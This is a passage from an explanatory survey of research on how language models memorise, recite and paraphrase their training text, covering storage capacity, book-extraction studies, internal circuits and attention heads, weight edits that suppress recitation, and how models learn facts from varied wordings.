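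Simple text is easier to memorise than complex text. Duan and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink a passage, and found that models memorised the more compressible passages from fewer copies. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens in passages, the models in nearly every run reproduced shorter stretches of the shuffled versions than of the originals. A model that can already predict most of a sentence from the general patterns of English has less left to store.

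*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this. About 79% of the memorised passages had low redundancy, meaning that little of their wording was predictable. But most of the training text may have low redundancy too, so the figure doesn't show that low redundancy helps a model memorise a passage.

Zhang and colleagues also report that repetition barely affects passages that Pythia 12B has memorised. As the number of copies rose from 0 to 60, the average overlap between the model's output and the original went from 0.95 to 0.99. But the memorised group consists of passages with high overlap to begin with, so the average had little room to increase.

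### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure the most a model can store. They trained small models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Recording one token takes 11 bits, so recording a sequence takes 704. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁴, someone with access to the model could record it in 104 bits, so the model must have stored the other 600. The researchers added up the stored bits across the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose at first and then levelled off at about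 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 of the sequences.

The figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights. It also depends on the set-up:

- Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.
- An earlier estimate based on made-up facts, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites, was about 2 bits.
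- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to a different task and family of models, and arrived at 0.78.

If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of that size whose training text takes up around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Such a model can't contain a complete copy of its training data.

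We can't tell from a model's capacity which parts of its training text it contains. A novel takes up less than a megabyte, so the weights would have room for thousands of novels if they stored nothing else. Users also can't necessarily extract the information a model has stored. In the example above, the model has stored 85% of the information in the sequence, but its chance of writing the sequence is still only 1 in 2¹⁰⁴.

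Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after removing all duplicates. To exclude general knowledge of English, they counted only the bits a model saved beyond what a reference model trained on more data would save. With small datasets, the models memorised nearly everything. Once there was more data than they could store, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. With enough data, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. A prefix test therefore seems unable to detect memorisation of the average passage in a large dataset without duplicates. This result doesn't cover the many duplicated passages in real training data, or passages that are far from average.

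### Two hundred books

The share of a book that can be extracted varies enormously. In the study that extracted Harry Potter, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They ran the usual 50-token prefix test from every tenth character of each book. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one continuation that the model would generate with a probability above a chosen threshold.

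The table gives the coverage of two novels at a threshold of 1%. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, but that average includes nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A company that quotes the average or an author who points to *1984* is therefore not describing the typical book.

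Model size explains only part of the variation. At a threshold of one in a thousand, Llama 3.1 70B covers 49.1% of *The Alchemist* by Paulo Coelho. Two models of about the same size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, cover 3.9% and 5.8%. Among Meta's models, newer versions typically memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Llama 3 was trained on far more text than Llama 1, and dilution alone should have made it memorise less of each book. The newer training data may contain more copies or quotations of popular books, but Meta hasn't published that data.

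Models memorise some passages partly because they are widely quoted. The seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four are famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama.

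In the Hubble experiments, where popular and unpopular books had the same numbers of copies inserted into the training data, popularity made almost no difference to memorization. Fame therefore probably increases memorization mainly by increasing the number of copies.

Longer prompts also draw out more memorised text, though they don't change the weights. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, because the extra context raises the probability of text that the model had already memorised. A longer prompt can't extract text that the model hasn't memorised. At every prefix length, the model failed to reproduce some parts of Coates's book and all of a novel published after its training, except the novel's copyright notice.

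### Two passages with the same number of copies

Eichin and colleagues easily found passages that Pythia doesn't reproduce despite more than five copies in its training data. Researchers can explain some of these cases after the fact. One passage may have come up later in training than another, have near-copies that an exact count misses, or be easier to predict from ordinary English.

Researchers can't yet predict from a dataset which passages a large model will memorise. An earlier group that included Biderman posed this problem in 2023 and tried to forecast a large model's memorisation from smaller models and from its own early checkpoints. The checkpoints worked better, but the group judged the results insufficient. Biderman and colleagues still list the problem as open in 2026. They suspect that memorisation depends on three factors together: how much capacity the model has left, how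 well it handles language at that point in training, and what other text is competing for the same weights. No theory yet combines the three.

Eichin and colleagues came closer to identifying the memorised passages by waiting until training was under way. Half of their sampled passages were memorised, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 256 updates, a simple classifier was right about 67% to 69% of the time. After 10,000, it was right 84.4% of the time using only the penalty on each passage, and 90.6% when it also used alignment and the other measurements. By 40,000 updates, accuracy had reached 96.1%.

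The classifier is partly detecting memorisation rather than predicting it, since much of the memorising has already happened by update 10,000. It would also work less well on ordinary training data, where memorised passages are rare. If 1% of passages were memorised and the classifier misclassified 10% of both memorised and unmemorised passages, only about one in 12 of the passages it flagged would be memorised. Calculating the alignments for an entire dataset would also take too much computing power.

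The alignments partly explain why a model memorises one passage and not another with the same number of copies. Memorisation is more likely when training on the passage does more to help the model reproduce it, and training on other text does less to undo that. Researchers don't yet know why a particular passage has this advantage.

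## What happens inside the network when a recitation starts and continues

The network recites a memorised passage by computing it one token at a time, with components that it also uses for everything else it writes. It doesn't store the passage as a block of text that it can output all at once. Researchers can find out which components a recitation depends on by changing them or the numbers that pass between them.

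Language models of this kind are transformers, which are networks built in layers. A transformer turns each token in the context into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "Dursley" can reflect the "Mrs." before it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the final position into a raw score for each possible next token.

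### Swapping numbers between two runs

The main tool for this research is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two different prompts and saves the numbers each component produces. The researcher then repeats one run but replaces one component's numbers with those saved from the other run. If the next token changes, the model was relying on that component at that point, and if it stays the same, the model probably wasn't.

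Huang and colleagues used this method on the Dursley sentence, replacing numbers from the prompt with numbers from random text. The token "thank" after "perfectly normal," depended on the part of the prompt that triggers the recitation. The next token, "you", didn't depend on it, presumably because most models would write "you" after "thank" anyway.

When researchers inserted passages into Pythia's training data, some of the tokens the model later recited depended on the trigger, the text that prompted the recitation. The share of these tokens fell as the recitation went on. Other tokens followed from ordinary grammar, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one. Where a passage had no clear structure, each recited token tended to depend on more tokens in the trigger, and those trigger tokens were relatively rare. A model may therefore memorise only some of a passage's tokens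 and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of the language.

### Starting a recitation and keeping it going

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), Lasy, Knees and Woltran used patching to compare how a recitation starts with how it continues. They gave GPT-Neo 125M, a very small open model, the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training data. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 4,047 cases.

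The researchers then shortened these prompts until the model's output diverged from the memorised text. They measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share, and set the cutoff at 0.3.

One of the passages is about Franz Beckert, who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. In the training data, the entry continues with the heading "References" and the category "1907 births", and the model could recite this. When a slightly shorter prompt stopped after the mention of the Olympics, the model instead wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin, Germany, even though its weights still contained the memorised ending. This new continuation has a BLEU score of 0.02.

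A single token can determine whether a model continues reciting its training text. In an entry on Fazalur Rehman, the training text follows "is a Pakistani" with "field", but the model writes "politician" and then "who". If researchers supply "field", the model correctly continues with "hockey".

Lasy and colleagues built one dataset for starting a recitation and another for continuing it:

- **Starting:** The model is about to leave the memorised text. For example, after "South Korean fencer" it prefers "who", while the training text has a full stop. The researchers paired this prompt with a similar one that the model hadn't memorised, about a South Korean sprinter, after which it does prefer a full stop.
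- **Continuing:** The researchers used the same shortened prompt twice. They added the next memorised token to one copy and the model's own choice to the other, as with "field" and "politician".

They looked for a circuit in each dataset, meaning a small set of connections between components that accounts for the difference between the paired prompts. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 connections. Testing them one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of swapping each connection from gradients. They then searched for the smallest set that produced at least 85% of the effect of swapping everything:

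share of the effect = (result after swapping the circuit − result with no swap) / (result after swapping everything − result with no swap)

They set aside any circuit with more than 5% of the connections as too noisy. The table shows how three of the others did on both datasets.

| Circuit | Connections | Share of the effect on starting | Share of the effect on continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found from starting | 141 (0.43%) | 95% | 100% |
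| Found from continuing | 78 (0.24%) | 59% | 96% |
| Found from continuing | 14 (0.04%) | 41% | 98% |

The circuit found by studying how a recitation starts also controlled whether it continued. When the researchers replaced the circuit's values with those from the run that had left the memorised text, the model's accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97% to 13%. Swapping in the opposite direction raised it from 13% to 69%, and doing so with a larger starting circuit of 332 connections raised it to 88%.

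The circuits found for continuing a recitation were much worse at starting one. In the starting dataset, the memorised token's raw score is on average 1.36 below that of the model's own choice. Swapping everything put it 4.32 ahead, a change of 5.68, while swapping the 14-connection circuit put it 0.98 ahead, a change of 2.34. The smaller swap lowered both scores, and the memorised token came out ahead only because the score of the model's own choice fell further.

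This asymmetry suggests that starting a memorised passage takes more of the network than continuing it. But in the starting test, the values that push the model towards a full stop come from a text it hasn't memorised, so the circuit may carry a preference for a full stop rather than any memory of the fencer's entry. Random sets of connections had almost no effect, which supports the circuit findings. However, the circuits stopped working properly when the researchers replaced values with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt.

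Stopping a recitation was also easier than restoring one. On web pages from the same training collection, swapping the 14-connection circuit cut accuracy on the memorised token from 90.5% to 4.5%, but the reverse swap raised it from 5.2% to only 23.8%. After the circuit swap stopped a recitation, the model chose the expected alternative token only 18% of the time and usually produced some third token. When the researchers swapped everything, it chose the expected alternative 82% of the time. The circuit swap therefore partly disrupted the model's predictions, as well as redirecting it from reciting to writing something new.

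### Copying from the text so far

Each recited token joins the context that the model uses to predict the next one. This is why the word "field" was enough to keep the model reciting the memorised text, and why one wrong token can end a recitation.

The best-understood way for a transformer to reuse text in its context is the induction head, a type of attention head that researchers first described in 2021. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the context, an induction head raises the score of "ley" when "Durs" appears again.

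To find these heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The model can predict only the second half, by copying the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. When a model had a separate component for copying, the rest of the network developed only four.

Induction heads copy text that is already in the context, so they can't supply "thank you very much" if the user hasn't typed it. They can still help with a recitation once it has started, since many memorised passages repeat names and phrases. In a Wikipedia biography, for example, the surname typically appears many times.

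Copying from the context can also turn into paraphrase. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or names. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which is several tokens long, the token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token to write, while the word-copying heads attend to the word's last token, where the model tends to gather its meaning.

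The researchers tested what each kind of head does by switching heads off, fixing their outputs at an average value. Without its main token-copying heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still copy English words and translate. Without its main word-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

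With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B miscopied a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* about rereading "my comments to his lines". It wrote "my comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and moved the phrase "fiery orb". In the same test, Llama 3 8B rewrote four lines of Python code as one. Both outputs kept the meaning but not the exact wording.

These models had the original text in the prompt, and the experiment shows how exact copying can give way to rewording in that case. The same heads may not separate exact quotation from paraphrase when the source is in the weights.

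### Where the prompt sits

A recitation can also depend on the position of the prompt. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the training text came from public-domain books and the rest from web pages. They cut the books into sequences of 8,192 tokens, the most the models could take in at once, and repeated some of them up to 128 times.

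When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 sequences it had trained on 128 times. Recitation dropped sharply when the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens into the sequence. Longer prompts recovered only some of the loss, and the largest model was no less sensitive to where the prompt started than the 3-billion-parameter one.

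Every sequence began with a special marker for the start of a document, so the marker might have been the cue for recitation. The researchers retrained the smallest model so that its attention heads couldn't use the marker, and it recited just as well from a sequence's opening words alone.

In another experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated sequence with unrelated book text that differed in every copy. Some of the remaining text still appeared 128 times or more, but the models reproduced hardly any of it. The overlap between the output and the original stayed at about 0.18, the level for unrelated texts. In the ordinary set-up, the overlap for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.97.

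Yet the model had learned a good deal from the repetition. Its average probability for each correct token rose from about 1% for text it had trained on once to about 27% for text it had trained on 128 times. That is far too low to make an exact 50-token copy likely. The prompts also contained only the book text, and including the thousands of tokens that came before it in training might have worked better.

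This sensitivity to position can't apply to all memorised text, because Llama 3.1 70B recited most of the first Harry Potter novel from 50-token prompts that started at points throughout the book. Xu and colleagues likely found the sensitivity because they cut every copy of a sequence at the same place, so each passage always appeared at the same position. Copies and quotations of a famous novel on the web start in many different places, which would let a model start reciting the text from many points.

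When recitation failed in the ordinary set-up, the output often became repetitive. About 54% of the tokens in the original book text were distinct, compared with 25% in what the largest model wrote after prompts from sequences it had trained on once. Xu and colleagues suggest that failing to retrieve memorised text can cause this kind of repetition.

Their other experiments make that explanation doubtful, or at least incomplete. The models trained with unrelated opening text also failed to recite, but their output was much more varied. A small model trained only on books stopped reciting when its prompts started later in the sequence, yet it still wrote coherent text. Greedy decoding probably contributes to the repetition, because it can't escape a loop by chance. Induction heads may also contribute, since each repeated phrase gives them another example to copy. Whatever the cause, a model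 that can't recite a passage doesn't always invent something plausible.

### What memorised text shares with facts and arithmetic

Circuits describe how information moves through the network during a run. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied the weights instead. Working mainly with OLMo 2 7B, they tried to separate the weight changes that matter for memorised passages from those that matter for language in general.

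A direction is a fixed pattern of small changes to many weights at once. Its curvature is high if the model's prediction penalty rises steeply when the weights move in that direction, and low if the penalty hardly changes.

For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature because even a slight change along them can spoil the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 2 for all of them. Over the thousand passages, the first averages 0.1 and the second 2. Directions that serve only one memorised passage therefore look nearly flat on average, while those that serve many texts have higher average curvature.

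Calculating the curvature for every combination of weights is impossible in a model this large. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which combines two smaller tables for each block of weights:

curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

Table A records which patterns of numbers tend to enter the block, and table G records which patterns of change in the block's output affect the penalty. The symbol ⊗ pairs every pattern in A with every pattern in G, and each pair gives a direction in the weights. The researchers filled in both tables from about 20 million tokens of training text.

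The network used the flat directions more for memorised text. In one MLP layer, the flattest half of the directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text than to memorised text.

The researchers then removed the flattest directions from parts of three MLP layers, keeping enough of the others to preserve 60% of the total curvature. The share of a set of memorised 48-token passages that the model recited correctly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, where the model had to produce only the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

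The edit affected other abilities very unevenly. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained.

| Task | Performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its reasoning was the same as the original model's up to the final sum. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the least common kinds of fact. It fell by 78% for companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities.

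Rare facts and exact quotations seem to depend on similar, narrowly used parts of the weights. An edit that makes a model quote its training text less can also make it get more facts wrong, even if the model can still reason from a document it is given. Arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorised the answers to common sums or has a precise method for calculating that few other tasks use.

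Methods that don't measure curvature may also find these directions, and may work better in some models. One such edit, which simply removes the smallest components of a block of weights, cut recitation in the 7-billion-parameter model by almost the same amount, to 3.0% for passages and 17.5% for quotations. The curvature method did better on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model. Both edits made the larger model worse at predicting ordinary text.

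### Dedicated parts or general ability?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has components dedicated to recitation or recites using its general language ability. If it has dedicated components, removing them should stop recitation without affecting anything else the model does.

Some evidence links recitation to single attention heads. According to Lasy and colleagues, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) identified one head in GPT-Neo 125M that focuses on rare tokens and is crucial to memorisation. Eichin and colleagues found something similar in Pythia 1B. The model could recite most of their 64 sampled passages, but only six after they set one head in the lowest layer to zero.

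They also ranked individual weights by how much each had helped the model learn those passages. Setting about one weight in 50,000 to zero stopped all the recitation and raised the average penalty on other passages by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although the training updates that built the memories matched the passages best in MLP layers.

These results are weaker evidence for dedicated components than they first appear. Removing the single head raised the penalty on other passages by about 0.25, meaning the average probability of a correct token fell by about a fifth. The smaller edit did less damage, but Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 passages they then tested. They say the effects on other predictions are still unclear.

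Huang and colleagues argue that general ability contributes to recitation. An otherwise identical model trained without the inserted passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens, so predicting those tokens didn't require memory of the passages.

For the other tokens, the researchers copied internal values from the model that knew the passage into its twin. This could make the twin produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the twin processed the copied values with its own weights. In a few low layers, only around 30% did, so those layers probably contain some of the memorised information, but no single component carried a whole passage.

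Attempts to make a model forget a passage raise similar doubts. Huang and colleagues tested three methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using about a thousand altered prompts per passage. Some started or ended at a different point, and others replaced words with similar ones. With the two methods that retrain the model, the altered prompts raised the share of passages the model could still recite in full from 22% to 56%. The third method, which removes selected neurons (units inside the MLP layers), resisted the altered prompts better but often made the model repeat itself.

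*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a comparison of localisation methods in which researchers could pinpoint neurons that contributed to a memorised passage. Removing those neurons often affected the model's memory of other passages too.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads that seemed unnecessary from GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained an on–off control for each of its 1,200 heads, aiming to switch off as many as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Although the procedure didn't target memorised passages, removing 729 heads cut the number that the model could recite from 5,540 to 473.

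Many different sets of heads had this effect. Choosing the heads with a different language test produced different sets, but removing them still eliminated most of the recitation. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even further, to 330 passages, but also ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The chosen heads may still have supported other abilities, because the researchers tested the pruned model on the same kind of text they had used to choose the heads.

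Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured how strongly the model favoured its top choice. On memorised text, the top token's raw score was on average 7.7 above the runner-up's, which corresponds to odds of about 2,200 to 1. Removing the heads cut the gap to 3.9, or about 47 to 1. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.0 to 1.8. In the full model, heads concentrated almost all their attention on a single earlier token much more often when the text was memorised. The researchers note that they have shown only that these patterns occur together, not that one causes the other.

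The two sides' results may both be right, because a single wrong token spoils an exact copy, so damage to any of the many components that support a recitation may be enough to stop it. Removing a component can show that the recitation depends on it, but not that the component contains the passage. A better test is to transfer the component's contribution to a model that has never been trained on the passage. In that test, the second model produced only a token or two of the passage.

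On current evidence, recitation seems to use general language ability throughout, along with passage-specific information spread over many weights and somewhat concentrated in certain layers. Lasy and colleagues propose a similar division between a small circuit that triggers the recitation and a much more distributed store of text. Such a circuit could exist even if no component is devoted to storing the passage.

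Developers might be able to separate memorised content more cleanly by changing how they train a model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a method called Memorization Sinks, which activates a particular set of neurons for each training sequence, a step that ordinary training doesn't include. The memorised content collects in those neurons, where it is easier to remove without harming the model's general abilities.

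### From small models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) explains that researchers in this field typically use Pythia or GPT-NeoX because they need access to all of a model's training data, which few developers provide. The Llama model that recited Harry Potter has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-Neo 125M, the model in which researchers found the circuits for starting and continuing a recitation.

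Some findings don't hold even across small models. Eichin and colleagues stopped most recitation by removing one head in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more. They suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies of the same function. There is therefore little reason to expect a frontier model to have a 14-connection circuit for continuing a quotation, or a single head that controls all its recitation.

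The broader findings are more likely to hold. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes from several developers. Merullo and colleagues' edit sharply reduced recitation in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so they should need to memorise even fewer of a passage's tokens, which would tie recitation more closely to general ability.

Post-training could change how a recitation starts without removing the passage from the weights, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. Only the developers of frontier models have the weights and training data to repeat this work at full scale.

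## Light edits, paraphrase and recombination

Training often teaches a model the content of a passage without making any one wording much more likely than others. The model then rewords the content or mixes it with material from elsewhere.

### One sentence 40 times, or 40 sentences once

Suppose two training datasets each mention an imaginary chemist, Marta Lindqvist, 40 times, and every mention says she was born in Uppsala. In the first dataset, all 40 use the sentence "Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala." In the second, each mention is worded differently, with phrases such as "Marta Lindqvist came into the world in Uppsala" or "Marta Lindqvist, a native of Uppsala".

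In the first dataset, every mention raises the scores of the same tokens in the same order, so the probability concentrates on that sentence. In the second, the wordings compete. As described earlier, training pushes a token's score up by 1 − p when the token comes next and down by p when it doesn't. If each wording starts with a different token after the name, that token's probability settles where the two pushes cancel:

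1/40 × (1 − p) = 39/40 × p, so p = 1/40

Each wording therefore gets a probability of at most 2.5%. But "Uppsala" appears in all 40, so the model is likely to name the town whichever wording it starts. If a biography has six such sentences and the model chooses each wording independently, any exact version has a probability of at most 0.025⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model could still get all six facts right nearly every time. It could also use a 41st wording that it learned from sentences about other people.

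### A different token, then back to the original

The smallest departure from a training passage is a change to one token. The edit stays light when the tokens after it don't depend much on the one that changed. If a model writes "completely" instead of "perfectly" in the Dursley sentence, "normal" is still a natural next word, and the rest of the quotation remains likely. But when GPT-Neo wrote "politician" instead of "field" in the Pakistani hockey player's entry, the change took it away from the original.

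Light edits tend to change synonyms, punctuation and details of the same kind, such as one Olympic year for another. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) cite work on older models which found that a notable share of the text generated by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had near-duplicates in the training data.

### Merging overlapping versions

Many passages exist on the web in several versions. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow almost the same template, with the name and a few details changed. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, searched for such variants in SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within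 50. They scanned 5% of the dataset and scaled up the counts.

To measure how much altered versions of a passage matter, the researchers trained four small models, of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, on data that included made-up 100-token passages and a set of altered versions of each. They then tested how well a model's probabilities separated these passages from similar ones left out of the training data, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered versions. For example, if ten altered versions have the same effect as six exact copies, each counts as about 0.6 of a copy.

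| Change made to each version | Worth, as a share of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 15% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

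The figures for replacing 10% and half of the tokens cover several models, and the others come from GPT-Neo 1.3B. These results explain how a model can memorise a passage that rarely appears in exactly the same form. The model assembles the passage from overlapping pieces, a process the researchers call mosaic memory.

An idealised case shows how this can lead to reworded output. Suppose a model trains on many versions of a 50-token passage, each with a tenth of its tokens changed at random places. At any position, about 90% of the versions agree. If the model's probabilities match those shares, greedy decoding writes the common original, even if no single version in the training data contains it in full. Random sampling makes about five substitutions on average. It rarely produces the exact original, but stays within five substitutions about 62% of the time. (This assumes that a changed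 token doesn't affect the ones after it.)

In templated text like the commune articles, a model gives the fixed phrases nearly all the probability at their positions, while the names and numbers vary from article to article. The model can easily reproduce the fixed phrases but fill in a detail from the wrong commune.

Shilov and colleagues mostly measured how well the models had memorized a passage, rather than what the models would write. In a smaller test, they had the models continue the passages with greedy decoding. Altered versions contributed about as much to near-copies in the output as they had to memorization.

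### Shared words or shared meaning?

Surprisingly, the table shows that copies of a passage with 15% of their tokens replaced by random ones, which badly distorts the meaning, did more for the model's memory of the passage than good paraphrases did. Paraphrases also helped more when they kept more of the original wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, Mistral's 16 and Llama's 8, and their scores followed the same order. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on meaning.

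*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* seems to point the other way. In that paper, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German and compared how training on each version would change a model's weights. In weaker models, the changes for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike, so training a strong model on a translation partly repeats training it on the original.

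Both results can hold, because learning what a text says is different from memorising how it says it. Kazdan and colleagues describe the update from a document as a sum:

update = part common to all text + part shared by texts with the same meaning + part specific to the wording

Assuming the wording parts of different versions are unrelated, they mostly cancel when added together, while the meaning parts build up. The formula gives the figures below for the 40 mentions of Marta Lindqvist, leaving out the common part. Each update is measured by its squared length (1 for a single mention), and meaning is assumed to account for 10% of that squared length.

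| Training data | Meaning part of the combined update | Wording part |
|---|---|---|
| 40 identical sentences | 160 | 1,440 |
| 40 different wordings | 160 | 36 |

The meaning part is the same in both cases, but the wording part goes from nine times the size of the meaning part to less than a quarter of it. The 10% figure is made up, and the calculation ignores how each update changes the next, but it shows how a model could learn a fact equally well from either dataset but memorise a sentence from only one.

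The balance may well change with model size. Shilov and colleagues added the passages to small models that were already pre-trained, and they note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. If meaning makes up a larger share of each update as models grow, as Kazdan and colleagues' measurements suggest, paraphrases should matter more in the largest models.

### Learning a fact instead of a sentence

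The calculation above assumes that a model can separate a fact from its wording, but older experiments show that it sometimes can't. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models* and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew each sentence from about 50 templates. Then they trained models about the size of GPT-2 from scratch on the biographies alone.

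Next, they trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the second group's biographies, but not on any questions about those people.

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers about the second group |
|---|---|
| One, with its sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
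| Five in different words, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five in the same words, in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the biographies. Given a biography's text up to a particular detail, it predicted the first token of that detail more than 99% of the time, but it couldn't use the detail outside the biography. Making the model more than five times larger and training it on the biographies 1,350 times didn't help. The exception was the birth date, which it got right for 33% of people, probably because the date always came straight after the name.

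Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause in the network's internal numbers. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from those numbers at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the token just before the employer, where it was almost always right. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the name had appeared.

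So the first model had linked the employer to all the text before it, something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT worked for Meta". A question that gives only the name doesn't include that text. The other model had linked the employer to the name, so it could state the employer in an answer or in any other sentence.

Varied biographies of a person aren't strictly necessary for a model to answer questions about them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the model answered 86.6% correctly from one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one. This probably matters for models trained on web text, where a famous person's birthplace appears in thousands of different sentences and an obscure person's may appear in one. A model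 can learn from text about famous people to attach facts to names, then do the same for obscure people.

Variety also makes any particular text harder to recite. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), counts about 11 trillion possible biographies per person (50⁶ × 6!) from these templates and sentence orders. A model that has learned the scheme can write a correct biography with almost no chance of repeating one it trained on.

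More recent work follows the learning as it happens. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies but held back some templates for each person, so that a correct prediction couldn't come from a memorised sentence. Their model, with 44 million parameters, went through three phases:

1. It quickly learned general patterns, such as which universities are common.
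2. It stopped improving for a while, and did no better than a model that knew nothing about any individual. With more people in the data, this plateau lasted almost proportionally longer.
3. It began to connect individual people with their own details.

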